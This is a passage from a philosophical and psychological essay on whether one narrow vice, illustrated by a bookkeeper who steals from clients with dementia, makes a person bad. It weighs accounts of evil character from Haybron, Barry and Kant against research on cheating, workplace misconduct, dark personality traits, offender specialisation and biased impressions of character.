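It isn't obvious how to measure the intensity of a narrow disposition. Daniel Haybron's description of extreme cruelty in *Consistency of character and the character of evil* (2002) includes both a tendency to perform many cruel acts and a tendency to perform the cruellest ones. By the first measure, the bookkeeper's vice is mild, because she has stolen from only four people. But intensity in Hurka's sense is how strongly a motive moves her when it is present. She has acted on her greed every time, and has kept up false entries for weeks to hide the thefts. An alcoholic who spends most of the year on a ship with no drink aboard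 doesn't have a weaker craving than one who lives above a pub. Similarly, a rare trigger means the bookkeeper steals less often, but it doesn't make her any less greedy when she does steal.

It is also hard to say what the object of her vice is. She wants money for a holiday, which isn't bad in itself, but neither is the fee a contract killer wants. Todd Calder's account of evil motives, which the encyclopedia describes, handles such cases better. On his account, a desire can count as evil even if the person doesn't want the harm for its own sake. It is enough that she wants something she can't have without significant harm to someone else, and that her goal isn't worth the harm. The bookkeeper can't have the client's savings unless the client loses them, and a holiday is worth less than the client's place in a decent care home.

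### Soprano and Chad

Most of the published debate concerns what makes a person evil, which is a stricter term than "bad". So even if a single vice isn't enough to make a person evil, it may be enough to make her bad. And if a person can be evil despite having some virtues, she can also be bad despite having them.

Haybron defends a strong form of the consistency account, on which evil people have no good side and morality moves them little, not at all, or in the wrong direction. They can still be clever, charming or determined, because these aren't moral virtues. A weaker version would allow them a trace of kindness, as long as it made no difference to their character as a whole. Barry explains that Haybron rejects this version because of ne'er-do-wells, who care about other people but never enough to do anything for them. They have no virtue worth mentioning, yet they hardly seem evil.

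Some people are evil on either account. Robert Alton Harris murdered two sixteen-year-olds after stealing their car, ate their leftover hamburgers, and laughed when his brother felt sick. His callousness was plainly extreme, and if his sister was right that all the goodness in him had been destroyed, he also had no virtues. To choose between the two accounts, we have to look at people whose characters seem more mixed.

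Haybron's example is Tony Soprano, the gangster in the television series. Soprano goes to a hospital intending to smother his mother, and he kills two men he has called his best friend. But he shows his daughter real warmth when he takes her to visit colleges, and he sometimes regrets what he has done. Haybron thinks Soprano isn't evil, and concludes that the extremity account is wrong because it implies that he is. One of his reasons is that decent people are sometimes disappointed in Soprano, whereas nobody expects an evil person to do better. He also thinks Soprano gets on reasonably well with his family, who are basically good, and that evil people don't fit in with good ones.

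Barry doubts both reasons. Whether decent people can get along with evil ones is an empirical question, and we may want to believe that they can't because getting along with an evil person feels too much like approving of him. Soprano also doesn't fit in very well, since he kills his cousin and his nephew and alienates his children. His family isn't especially good either. His wife knows where the money comes from, and his uncle tries to have him killed. As for disappointment, an evil person with some virtue could disappoint people too. Barry adds that Soprano is so terrible partly because he could have acted better, as his better moments show.

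We could make the same point about the bookkeeper. Her honest work for 146 clients shows that she knows how to keep honest accounts, so she can't say she never learned. But this is more a reason to blame her for the thefts than a measure of how bad her character is. Barry, too, claims only that Soprano might be evil, if his vices are extreme enough and his modest virtues don't make up for them. He thinks this possibility is enough to keep Soprano from being a clear counterexample.

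Haybron's other example is Chad, from the film *In the Company of Men*. Chad persuades a colleague to join him in courting a young deaf woman so that they can both leave her. He enjoys telling her about the plan, and he later helps make his colleague lose his job. Chad says he wants revenge on women because his girlfriend left him, but she never did, and he just wanted to hurt someone. Haybron thinks Chad is evil because he has no good side, although he is much less dangerous than Soprano and may not often do serious harm. Haybron sees this as a problem for the extremity account.

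Barry answers that Chad's malice is extreme. The extremity account requires an evil person to be disposed to do serious harm, but he needn't do it often. This seems right, and it means that Chad can count as evil on both accounts, so his case doesn't help us choose between them. It also means that a person's vice can be extreme even if its trigger is so rare that she seldom has a chance to act on it.

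### Whether a little virtue makes a difference

Barry's best argument against Haybron uses a simpler case, a person as spiteful, unjust and cruel as anyone could be, with nothing good about him. If he becomes slightly more patient and changes in no other way, the strong consistency account implies that he was evil before and isn't now. It is very hard to believe that so small a change could make so much difference. Barry points out that we don't judge very good people this way, since a saint who becomes a little impatient is still a saint.

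Calder gives a less extreme example, which is closer to the bookkeeper. Bob loves to torture children and does it often, but he feels genuine compassion for old people and volunteers at a care home. The consistency account implies that Bob isn't evil, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that most people would think torturing children for fun is enough to make him evil. Haybron could reply that Bob is a dreadful person but not an evil one. Either way, it would be absurd to deny that Bob is a bad person, so a person can be bad without being bad throughout.

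The consistency account also describes evil people only by what they lack, which is another weakness. *Moral Saints, Moral Monsters, and the Mirror Thesis* cites Rousseau's view that people in a state of nature would have neither virtues nor vices, because they would have no idea of duty. Since they lack virtue completely, the consistency account would count them as evil unless we excused them in some other way. An evil person on this account might not want to do anything wrong. Haybron allows that some evil people actively oppose what is good, but Barry thinks this brings Haybron's view close to the extremity account, because a strong desire to do terrible things looks like an extreme vice.

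Barry also argues from the case of saints. Martin Luther King was unfaithful to his wife, and Gandhi was estranged from his family. If saints had to be free of vice, there would be few or none. It seems better to say that King was a saint despite his faults because his courage was so great. Barry thinks evil people are in some sense the mirror image of saints. If so, an extreme vice should be enough to make someone evil despite some minor virtues. The philosopher Luke Russell, who defends a different account of evil, rejects the comparison. He thinks saints must be admirable in every way, whereas an evil person can be brave and loyal, and may be better at doing evil as a result.

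If we use the same rule for saints and evil people, it could give two answers about one person. Suppose someone has one trait at +40 and another at −40, perhaps because he repeatedly risks his life for strangers and also tortures prisoners. His courage would place him among the best people and his cruelty among the worst. Barry argues only that extreme vice can exist alongside modest virtue, and he doubts that an exceptionally cruel man's kindness could be more than modest. He may be right about kindness, but courage doesn't seem to conflict with cruelty in the same way. Vranas's view that such a person is neither good nor bad nor in between looks more attractive here than it does for the bookkeeper, who has no virtue as great as her vice.

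### Eichmann and the worst sort of person

Barry's account is harder to satisfy than it first appears, because he holds that nobody is evil if there could be a morally worse sort of person. If the cruel man becomes slightly more patient, he seems slightly better than he was, so by this test he should no longer be evil. Barry replies that judgements of character reach a lowest point. Once someone is vicious enough, a little more or less vice doesn't make him a different sort of person.

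Adam Morton, reviewing Barry's later book *Evil and Moral Psychology*, thinks the test still excludes people we would expect it to include. He imagines a sadist who commits genocide but is careful about important matters and attentive to his friends. This man's character could become worse if he neglected his friends, so on Morton's reading of the test he isn't evil. The test brings back something like the consistency account, because a good side can again keep a person from counting as evil. The poisoning nurse wouldn't count as evil either if she were kind to her colleagues. The extremity account doesn't need this test and is more convincing without it.

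The test excludes Eichmann only if he was merely callous and selfish, as Hannah Arendt's report on his trial sometimes suggests, and not full of hatred like Hitler. Historians disagree about what he was like. Barry thinks it is a merit of his account that it leaves us undecided when we don't know how intense someone's vices were.

Haybron's strong consistency account has its own difficulty with Eichmann. At his trial, Eichmann said that he had helped a half-Jewish relative emigrate to Switzerland, and that he had apologised to a leader of Vienna's Jewish community after slapping him but the slap had continued to bother him. We have good reason to doubt his sincerity. But if either the kindness or the regret was sincere, the account implies that Eichmann, who organised the deportations, was not evil because of one small kindness or pang of regret.

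Alfred Archer criticises Barry from the other side in *Evil and Moral Detachment* (2016). He thinks that if anyone was evil, Eichmann was, so an account that implies otherwise must be wrong. Arendt traced Eichmann's crimes to thoughtlessness, and Archer doubts that this was an extreme vice, partly because it would have done little harm in almost any other time and place. He also complains that Barry's account explains very little, because knowing that someone had extremely vicious traits doesn't help us much to understand how he could bring himself to do such things.

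Archer's first point does not excuse every agent whose disposition is narrow. Eichmann's unthinking obedience could have led him to do useful work under a decent government. The bookkeeper's greed would also do little harm in a town without dementia, but it is a disposition to steal from helpless people, so it does harm whenever it operates. We might also doubt that "thoughtlessness" adequately describes what was wrong with Eichmann. Someone who can organise the deportation of millions without caring what happens to them is about as callous as a person can be, even if he hates nobody.

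### What a person does when nobody is pressing her

Haybron and Barry disagree mainly about how much of a person's character has to be bad. Theorists also disagree about how often an evil person has to do, feel or want evil things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "regularity accounts" for views on which an evil person does so habitually. John Kekes, for example, describes evil people as regular sources of evil. If "regular" means "frequent", someone whose trigger comes up once in ten years won't qualify. Russell objects that a killer may brood for years and then murder several people in one day. A defender could reply that the brooding is itself a regular evil feeling, but this wouldn't help with a killer stranded on a desert island. He might think only about food and shelter for years and have no evil desires, but they would return as soon as he saw another person.

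On dispositional accounts, whether a person is evil depends on what she is disposed to do, which avoids this problem. But if any disposition to do evil makes a person evil, Milgram's obedience experiments suggest that most people are evil. Russell's account therefore requires a strong disposition to do evil in conditions that favour the person's autonomy. She must be very likely to do evil, not merely capable of it, when nobody is deceiving, threatening, coercing or pressuring her. Most of Milgram's participants were under pressure, so their behaviour doesn't make them evil on this account.

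When we judge an agent by a narrow disposition, the kind of trigger may matter as well as how often it occurs. In Milgram's laboratory, the trigger was pressure. A bookkeeper who steals when nobody is watching, or a nurse who poisons patients when she is working alone, does harm when she has more freedom to do as she likes. If a person does harm only in such conditions, her harmlessness at other times is weak evidence that she is better than her harmful acts suggest.

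Russell's account makes sense only if it concerns what a person does when she is free and has an opportunity to do evil. If it required her to be strongly disposed to do evil whenever she is free, nobody would be evil, since even a serial killer doesn't kill most of the time he is free. So the nurse could still be evil even though she is also free on most of the shifts when she poisons nobody. She seems to meet Russell's standard, even if she sees an opportunity only in a patient with no relatives.

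The bookkeeper probably doesn't qualify as evil, but only because her thefts aren't grave enough. Most writers on evil think an evil action involves very serious harm. Claudia Card, for example, requires harm that makes life not worth living for the victim. A client's loss of his savings might do this if he could no longer pay for food or care, but usually it wouldn't.

Calder has two objections to Russell's use of autonomy. First, many of Milgram's participants were surprised and upset by what they were asked to do, and might have refused to take part again. If so, they never had a strong disposition to give the shocks, and we can explain why they weren't evil without mentioning autonomy. Second, Calder thinks we might reject Russell's assumption that most of us couldn't be evil people, whatever our surroundings. Perhaps ordinary people could become evil under a regime like Nazi Germany's,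 which would be a good reason to fear such regimes. The first objection doesn't help the bookkeeper, who stole again. The second shows that pressure may not always excuse a person's character, but it gives us no reason to excuse someone who wasn't under pressure.

Russell also requires the disposition to be highly fixed, so that an evil person is very unlikely to change. Calder doubts this as well. He describes Darlene, who has a firmly fixed disposition to do evil, and Geoff, who has the same disposition but is so capricious that he might lose it. It isn't clear that only Darlene is evil. The bookkeeper might give up stealing next year after a religious conversion, and we could still say she has a serious vice now.

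Barry holds a view close to Russell's. In *Evil Actions, Evildoers, and Evil People*, he argues that an evil person is simply someone disposed to do evil. Stanley Benn had offered a counterexample, a man who can't move or speak but spends his life hating everyone and enjoying their misfortunes. Barry answers that the man still has the disposition, just as a wrapped glass is still fragile. So a person can be evil without ever harming anyone, and the bookkeeper's twin could be as bad as her sister.

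Only Kekes's account directly discounts a disposition because its trigger is rare, and only if we take him to mean frequent wrongdoing. Haybron's does so indirectly, because an agent with a narrow disposition is likely to have some virtues elsewhere, but Bob and the slightly patient monster are strong evidence against his account. It seems best to let one sufficiently grave trait make a person bad, which is a weaker verdict than evil. The accounts of evil don't settle how grave the trait must be, because they were designed for the stricter term. The nurse's disposition is well past any reasonable threshold. The bookkeeper's is probably grave enough too, if she steals without a qualm, but it wouldn't be an obvious mistake to think her vice serious and still not quite enough to make her a bad person.

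### Kant on making one exception

Kant would reject the idea of a limit, because he thought nobody could be good in some parts and evil in others. In *Religion Within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793, 6:22–25), he argues against two common opinions: that people are a mixture of good and evil, and that they are neither.

Kant thinks that a temptation leads a free person to act only if she makes it part of the rule she acts on, which he calls her maxim. The moral law is also a motive for her, because she knows what it requires. So when she acts against it, she must have put some other motive first. And since the law applies to everything she does, she can't put it first in one part of her life and second in another. If she obeys it except when that would take too great a sacrifice, then her obedience always depends on the size of the sacrifice, and she isn't putting the law first even when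 she obeys it.

On this view, the bookkeeper's thefts affect how we should judge her honesty with everyone else. She might say that she puts honesty first with 146 clients and money first with four. Kant would say that she has a single policy of being honest unless a client is confused and nobody else can see the account. She follows the same policy when she sends an honest bill to a client with a good memory, where it happens to require honesty.

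Kant's view is the clearest example of judging an agent by one underlying principle. It is most convincing about someone who knowingly keeps a standing exception to the moral law, and less convincing about a person who has decided never to steal but sometimes gives in. Kant treats this second person as frail, which is the first of his three grades of evil in the will. The frail person tries to do what is right because it is right, but is too weak to carry it through. The impure person does what is right, but partly for some other reason, such as her reputation. The perverse person puts self-love above the moral law, and she is the one Kant calls evil, even if self-interest never leads her to do wrong.

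The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant ranks impurity as worse than frailty, although the frail person does wrong and the impure person doesn't. A bookkeeper who stole and hated herself for it would therefore be at an earlier stage of corruption than a colleague who never stole but was honest partly to protect her reputation, which many people would find hard to accept.

The usual objection is that Kant's view makes nearly everyone evil. A man who cheats at golf only against his brother-in-law and a nurse who poisons only patients without relatives have both made a standing exception to the moral law. If both have put self-love above that law, they are equally evil. The encyclopedia compares someone who tortures for pleasure with someone who tells the truth only to gain a good reputation. Most people think the torturer has an evil will and the other person merely lacks a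 good one, but Kant must call both wills equally evil.

A Kantian can reply that the conclusion is less strange than it sounds. Kant uses "evil" for anyone whose will isn't fully good, not just for the most despicable people, and this quite plausibly includes nearly everyone. He believed it himself, since he held that all human beings have a tendency to put their own interests above the moral law and can't get rid of it. Paul Formosa thinks this is a useful warning that even the best people can go back to doing evil. The Kantian can also say that a murder is a far greater wrong than a false score, even if the nurse and the golfer have made the same kind of choice.

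This reply shows that Kant's view isn't absurd, but it also makes his verdict less useful. If the golfer and the nurse are both evil in Kant's sense, we still need another way to explain why the nurse is a much worse person, and not only why what she did is worse. The intensity of her vice and the badness of its object seem to explain the difference, but Kant's ranking includes neither.

One exception also may not always show what a person ranks highest. Even if the moral law allows no exceptions, people often hold conflicting principles without noticing. A father might sincerely believe in treating people fairly, yet for years give his daughter more housework than his son. It seems wrong to say that he never cared about fairness, particularly if he changes as soon as someone points out the difference. The bookkeeper can't claim that she hasn't noticed the conflict, since she waits until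 she has sole control of an account.

Even if we don't accept Kant's conclusion, it is worth looking for an underlying principle before we apply the other rules, because what we find can change the scores. Suppose one of the nine good traits in the invented profile is honesty with ordinary clients, and the judge finds that it always depended on the clients being able to check. If the judge lowers that trait from +6 to 0, the sum falls from +14 to +8. If two other good traits turn out to depend on the same thing, the sum falls to −4. But if the judge finds that the vice comes from a greed that conflicts with everything else the agent cares about, the other nine scores can stay as they are.

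### Whether a list of traits is enough

Given these difficulties, someone might say that we don't need a rule for reaching an overall verdict. The bookkeeper is generous to her friends, patient with her colleagues, honest with clients who can check and dishonest with those who can't. Once we know this, it isn't clear what we would learn from hearing that she is also a bad person. Doris, who doubts that a person's traits are uniformly good or uniformly bad, would expect most people to have a mix of both.

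Barry discusses a case that seems to support this view, in which a man is kind to his fellow citizens and cruel to foreigners. In everyday speech we might call him both kind and cruel, and Barry thinks this makes sense as shorthand for being kind in one area of life and cruel in another. But he adds that if the man is exceptionally cruel to foreigners, his kindness is probably modest at best. Here the man's cruelty affects Barry's judgment of his kindness, which a list that recorded each trait separately would not show.

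The view has advantages. A list doesn't require anyone to decide whether a vice is worth −40 or −60, and it is less likely to encourage contempt for the whole person. It is also more useful than a one-word verdict. Anyone choosing a bookkeeper would rather know exactly whom she steals from than hear only that she is bad, or that she is good on the whole.

But a list of traits gives the nurse's punctuality as much space as her poisonings. Suppose she stops poisoning patients and starts being late for work. Her list still has one fault on it, but she has become a much better person, and we can't say so without treating some faults as more important than others. A defender of the list can accept this and still refuse to call her good or bad overall, just as someone can say that a lake is warmer than last week without giving it a single temperature.

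A list of traits also leaves out how the traits are connected. Two bookkeepers might have the same list, even though one is honest with most of her clients because she cares about them and the other because they might catch her cheating. A defender of the list could add these reasons and put the gravest traits first. The list would then contain nearly everything we wanted to know about a bookkeeper, including most of what a judge relies on in calling her bad. But people who agreed on every line might still disagree about whether her gravest trait was grave enough to justify calling her bad.

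## What one bad trait predicts about the rest of a person

So far the judge has known how the bookkeeper treats her friends, her colleagues and all 150 of her clients. Most people who hear about her will know only that she robbed four people with dementia, and they may wonder whether she also cheats on her taxes or lies to her family. To answer them, we need to know whether bad traits tend to go together in people, and psychologists and criminologists have collected a good deal of evidence on this. We also need to know whether ordinary observers weigh that evidence properly, since they could be right that bad traits go together and still be far too sure about her.

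### Children who cheat on one test and not another

In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May describe how they tried to measure honesty by giving about 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat. In one test, they collected the children's exam papers, secretly recorded the answers, and returned the papers with a key so that the children could mark their own work. Any child who then changed an answer had cheated. In another, the children had to put dots inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so difficult that a high score meant the child had peeped. Other tests gave them a chance to exaggerate their results in athletic contests or to keep coins from a puzzle box.

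The correlation between pairs of tests averaged about 0.23. Suppose that half of the children cheat on each of two tests. At that correlation, about 62% of those who cheated on the first test would cheat on the second, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. So cheating on the first test is some evidence that a child will cheat on the second, but a teacher who expected every cheat to cheat again would be wrong nearly four times in ten.

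Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a collection of habits tied to particular situations, and Doris and other sceptics about broad traits have relied on their results. But any single test is a poor measure of a child's honesty. If tests correlate with one another at 0.23, the standard formula for combining them implies that children's total scores on nine tests would correlate at about 0.73 with their totals on nine similar ones. In 1963, Roger Burton reanalysed the most reliable of the original tests and also found more consistency than Hartshorne and May had claimed.

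This means we learn much more about someone from their record across many different temptations than from any one act. But the bookkeeper's four thefts all took place under the same conditions, so we learn little from them about how she would act under different ones.

The strength of the temptation also matters. Time magazine reported that 3% of the 245 children May tested at a Manhattan school cheated even while teachers watched them closely. Very few children cheat in front of a teacher, so we can probably infer more about a child who does than about one who cheats only when the teacher leaves the room.

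More recent research has used personality questionnaires. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies of cheating to better estimate how much cheating depends on basic personality traits. People who score high on the trait Honesty-Humility tend to cheat less in such studies. The questionnaires cover many areas of life, so this too suggests that honesty is somewhat general, although many individuals may be exceptions to a tendency found across thousands of people.

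### Infidelity and misconduct at work

Cheating on a test is minor, and the people who took these tests were mostly children or volunteers. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, studied more serious misconduct by adults. In 2015, hackers published the customer data of Ashley Madison, a website for married people looking for affairs. The researchers used names and credit card addresses to identify the police officers, financial advisers and executives who had paid to use it.

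Researchers compared people with a record of misconduct at work with similar people who had none. They matched each Chicago police officer with a record of complaints to an officer of similar age and experience from the same district. They matched financial advisers by employer, county and experience. They also compared people whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had sued for fraud or insider trading with financial advisers of the same sex and similar age in the same county.

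| Group | Number with misconduct | Paid users among them | Paid users in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male police officers | 960 | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Male financial advisers | 1,319 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| SEC defendants | 613 | 4.1% | 2.3% |

The difference for SEC defendants is only weakly significant, but it is clearer when the researchers also count accounts matched by email address (8.3% against 3.4%). The fourth setting was public companies, about 5.6% of which faced a shareholder class action or had to correct their financial statements in a given year. The chance was 5.6 percentage points higher, or roughly double, if the chief executive or chief financial officer had a paid account.

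One possible explanation is that some people are more willing than others to betray anyone who trusts them. But people who pay for an affair with their own credit card may also be reckless, and reckless people may break more rules at work or get caught more often. The study can't easily separate these explanations. Accounts held by other senior executives didn't predict company misconduct, which is some evidence against a third explanation, that dishonest companies attract dishonest people. Griffin and colleagues also acknowledge that the website's customers may differ from other people who have affairs.

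Even if we accept the correlation, it is modest. About 97% of the officers and advisers with a record of misconduct had no paid account that the researchers could find. A company whose chief executive had a paid account still had close to a 90% chance of getting through the year without a lawsuit or a correction. Past misconduct at work is a better predictor. A paid account only about doubles the odds of misconduct, while advisers who have broken the rules before are five times as likely to break them again, according to earlier research that Griffin and colleagues cite.

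People can also deceive their spouse about one thing and not another. *Money lies and extramarital ties* (2022) compared people who had deceived their spouse about money, had an affair, or done both with people who had done neither. Some had lied about money but been faithful, and others had been unfaithful but honest about money.

### From a correlation to one person

Bayes' rule shows how much a correlation should change our view of one person. Suppose that 20% of people would cheat in business, and that 40% of these people have had an affair, compared with 20% of everyone else. In a group of 1,000 people, 200 would cheat in business, and 80 of them have had an affair. Of the 800 who wouldn't cheat, 160 have had an affair. So 240 people have had an affair, and 80 of them would cheat in business. In symbols, where C means "would cheat in business" and A means "has had an affair":

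P(C | A) = P(A | C) × P(C) ÷ P(A) = 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 0.24 = 1/3

Learning about the affair should therefore raise our estimate of the chance that someone would cheat in business from 20% to about 33%. An investor choosing between two otherwise identical partners would have a reason to prefer the faithful one. But two-thirds of people who have had affairs wouldn't cheat in business, so it would probably be wrong to conclude that a particular unfaithful husband would. Learning that someone has not had an affair lowers the chance only from 20% to about 16%.

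The answer depends on how common business cheating is. If only 5% of people would cheat in business, learning of the same affair would raise the chance that the husband is a business cheat from 5% to about 9.5%. If 20% would, affairs would have to be more than four times as common among business cheats as among other people before we should think an unfaithful husband more likely than not to cheat in business.

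We should also give such a correlation less weight once we know more about the person. Suppose an employer hears about the thefts and thinks there is a one in three chance that the bookkeeper also steals from 1 in 20 of her ordinary clients. An auditor then checks the other 146 accounts and finds nothing wrong. If she did steal from 1 in 20, the chance of 146 clean accounts would be about 0.06%, so the employer's estimate should fall to about 3 in 10,000.

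But the audit covers only clients who could have checked their statements, so it provides almost no evidence of how she would treat a client in a coma.

### A common core of bad traits

Many kinds of wrongdoing might share a common cause even if the link between any two of them is weak. In *The Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018) argue that several unpleasant traits share one. They call it D, the dark factor of personality, and define it as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or enjoying the harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

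In four studies with more than 2,500 participants, Moshagen and colleagues found that traits such as narcissism, spitefulness, sadism and psychopathy overlapped enough to treat them as different forms of one disposition, which they call D. A person's score on one of these traits therefore helps predict her scores on the others. D also predicted several kinds of selfish and dishonest behaviour. Some of the measures involved real consequences, so the result doesn't depend only on what people say about themselves.

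Later work supports the idea. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) used seven samples totalling more than 165,000 people to develop shorter questionnaires for measuring D directly. *The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences* (Hilbig and colleagues, 2022) notes that D predicts many kinds of behaviour in which people gain at others' expense. This is evidence for a tendency that people have to different degrees, but weaker evidence that the tendency causes the behaviour, because a common factor could also summarise several causes that often occur together.

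The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* compares D to general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test usually do well on others, but someone with a high overall score can still be poor at mental rotation. Similarly, according to the article, D may appear mostly as narcissism in one person and mostly as psychopathy in another. So a person with a high D score may not have every dark trait to a high degree.

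The bookkeeper might not have a high D score. Her excuses about unclaimed money fit the definition of D well, because it includes beliefs that justify the harm. But a questionnaire would also cover the rest of her life, and she lends money to friends without pressing them to repay it. Averaging across many situations could hide the one that matters, as it did with the bully and the rebel, who had the same average level of aggression. A low score therefore shouldn't reassure a client with dementia, though her thefts alone wouldn't justify a high one.

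### Whether offenders specialise

Someone who steals from clients with dementia might also have committed quite different offences. Most research finds that offenders who commit many kinds of crime, whom criminologists call generalists, are more common than specialists, who keep to one kind. For example, *Implications of sex offender classification on reporting demographic characteristics*, a study from one part of Australia, found that about half of the crimes committed by three groups of sex offenders were neither sexual nor violent.

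Men who are violent at home are an especially useful comparison for the bookkeeper, because some of them seem harmless everywhere else. Piquero, Brame and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Offending Activity of Criminal Domestic Violence Suspects*, looked at the earlier arrests of domestic violence suspects in four American cities. Of the suspects with earlier arrests, 4.4% in Omaha, 6.6% in Colorado Springs, 12.6% in Charlotte and 23.4% in Milwaukee had been arrested only for violence. The rest had at least one earlier arrest for something else, such as theft or a drug offence.

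These figures seem to show that very few such men are specialists, but they leave out every suspect with no earlier arrest. In Charlotte, 539 of 650 suspects had no earlier arrest on record, although the records covered only five years and one state. Some of these men may have hurt nobody outside their homes. The figures also don't separate violence within the family from violence against strangers, so a man with two arrests for fighting in bars would count as a specialist.

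Howard and Kebbell (2026), in *Examining Domestic and Family Violence Typologies Using Queensland Police Data*, found a rather different pattern in a much larger sample. They took 10,956 men whom Australian police had recorded for domestic violence and used a computer to group those with similar records. About 47% fell into a group the researchers call "family-only". The typical man in this group had 10 recorded offences, mostly domestic violence and traffic offences, and none for theft or assault. Another 41% had a wider range of offences, and 11% had long and varied records, typically with 64 offences. The remaining men, less than 1% of the sample, had committed homicide offences.

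The 47% is in line with earlier studies, but the data can't establish that the men labelled "family-only" were violent only towards family. The police records usually didn't specify whether the victim of an assault was a partner or a stranger, and they omit unreported offences. Many men in this group also had driving offences, so they weren't otherwise law-abiding. Carney, Kebbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Offending Patterns of Intimate Partner Violence*, also used Queensland police records. They found six patterns of offending among men and four among women, ranging from a few minor offences to long and violent records.

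The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Piquero and colleagues asked how many men with a past arrest had been arrested only for violence, so a single drug arrest made a man a generalist. Howard and Kebbell grouped men by their whole pattern of offences, so a man with a speeding fine could still be in the family-only group. Both studies are consistent with many men who are violent at home also committing other crimes, and a large minority committing few or no serious ones.

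Piquero and colleagues also describe research that followed about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Terrie Moffitt and her colleagues found that abusing a partner and committing other crimes were moderately related but distinct. Many of the abusers, though not all, had also been violent to people outside their relationships. People prone to anger and distress were more likely both to abuse a partner and to commit other crimes, which may partly explain the connection.

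Partner killings, the most serious cases, are hard to predict from either a record of partner violence or a record of other crimes. Péloquin, Chopin and colleagues (2024), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, studied the criminal histories of people who killed their partners. Some had a long record of partner violence, which had often begun with violence outside the home. Others had long records of assault, theft and drug offences but little or no recorded violence against a partner before the killing.

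Knowing why someone specialises may help us predict what else she will do. *Child-to-Parent Violence Specialist and Generalist Perpetrators* found that girls who were violent only toward their parents tended to have suffered more violence at home. The researchers suggest that these girls may have been reacting to their surroundings. If so, we would have little reason to fear them at school. The bookkeeper's clients did nothing to provoke her, so we can't explain her thefts this way, but we still have no particular reason to expect her to hit anyone.

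### Why one bad act outweighs many good ones

People usually judge character without looking up how traits correlate. When they hear that someone has stolen from a confused old man, they feel they know what that person is like. Hearing that someone returned a lost wallet rarely has as strong an effect.

John Skowronski and Donal Carlston explained this difference in the late 1980s by how much each act tells us about a person. Honest people rarely steal, but dishonest people often behave honestly, so a theft separates the two groups much better than an honest act does. Their explanation also predicts that the pattern reverses for ability. A poor chess player can't play a brilliant game, but a brilliant player can lose a careless one, so the brilliant game should count for more. Their experiments supported both predictions. If people just paid more attention to anything bad, we would expect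 the careless game to count for more than the brilliant one.

Suppose a decent bookkeeper steals on 1 in 1,000 opportunities and a dishonest one on 1 in 10. A theft is then 100 times as likely from the dishonest bookkeeper, but an honest act is only 1.11 times as likely from the decent one (99.9% compared with 90%). It would take 45 honest acts to offset the evidence from one theft, even if we treated each act as independent evidence.

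If the act is minor, one lapse should count for much less. Suppose decent people exaggerate an expense claim on 10% of occasions and dishonest people on 20%. One exaggerated claim then only doubles the odds that someone is dishonest, and six honest claims are enough to cancel it. In a 2013 study, Peter Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues found that people take this into account to some extent, since an immoral act changed their impression of someone more if they thought such acts were rare.

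In *The Tipping Point of Moral Change*, Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien (2016) asked how much someone's behaviour has to change before other people think her character has changed. In some of their experiments, participants read about an ordinary office worker who began to do small kind things, such as holding doors open, or small unkind things, such as gossiping. They needed less evidence to decide that she had become a worse person than to decide that she had become a better one.

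This result is harder to justify by how much each act reveals. Nearly everyone gossips sometimes, so a few weeks of it shouldn't tell us much. The participants could argue that people have selfish reasons to start being pleasant, such as wanting a promotion, but rarely to start being unpleasant. This is a fair point about a person who wants something from her colleagues, but it doesn't show that people give it the right weight.

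People may also be less certain of their bad impressions of others than of their good ones. In *Beliefs about Bad People Are Volatile*, Jenifer Siegel and colleagues (2018) asked participants to predict how two strangers would choose between making money and sparing someone else painful electric shocks. Participants were less sure about the stranger who gave more shocks for money, and they changed their minds about him more quickly when his behaviour changed. So people can judge someone harshly for one bad act and still be ready to revise that judgement. These results seem to conflict with Klein and O'Brien's, perhaps because Klein and O'Brien's participants judged whether someone's character had changed, whereas Siegel's predicted what a person would do next.

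### Small acts and the good true self

How bad an act is differs from how much it reveals about a person's character. In *Moral Signals, Public Outrage, and Immaterial Harms* (2011), David Tannenbaum, Eric Uhlmann and Daniel Diermeier compared reactions to a man who beat his girlfriend and a man who beat his girlfriend's cat. People thought the man who beat the cat was the worse person, even though they thought beating the girlfriend was the worse act.

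This isn't necessarily a contradiction. Someone might think that more men would hit a partner in anger than would beat an animal that had done nothing to them, and that beating the animal is therefore a clearer sign of cruelty. Whether this is right depends on how the two kinds of men behave elsewhere. Research on domestic violence gives some support to the part about partners, since many men who are violent at home have little other serious crime on record. But it doesn't cover men who beat cats, and the participants weren't given evidence about how either kind of man behaves elsewhere.

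The same reasoning could make a narrow disposition look worse than a broad one. Suppose one manager insults all his staff and another insults only the one who uses a wheelchair. The first does more harm, but many people would think worse of the second because he has singled out a person for contempt. The bookkeeper also chooses her victims for their weakness. An observer could reasonably take this as a sign of contempt for helpless people, while recognising that it makes her less dangerous to everyone else.

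People's belief in a good "true self" discourages them from judging a whole person by one bad trait. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe told participants about people whose behaviour had changed. Participants were more likely to say that the change had brought out who the person really was if the behaviour had gone from bad to good. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes did this, because each group tended to see the true self in behaviour it approved of. In 2018, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found a similar tendency to see the true self as good in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among Americans with a low opinion of people in general.

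Someone who thinks like this might say that the bookkeeper's kindness to friends shows who she really is, and that her thefts don't. But if people say this about almost everyone, it can't help us tell her from a worse person. It is also suspicious that observers see whatever they approve of as someone's true self. The belief may be useful if it makes people more willing to help her change, but it isn't evidence that she will.

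The same observer can think both that the thefts show she is a bad person and that she is good deep down. The first judgement is mostly about what she is like now, and the second about what she is like essentially, or could become. The first is easier to test because only it clearly predicts what she will do with the next client.

### Whether the extra weight is a bias

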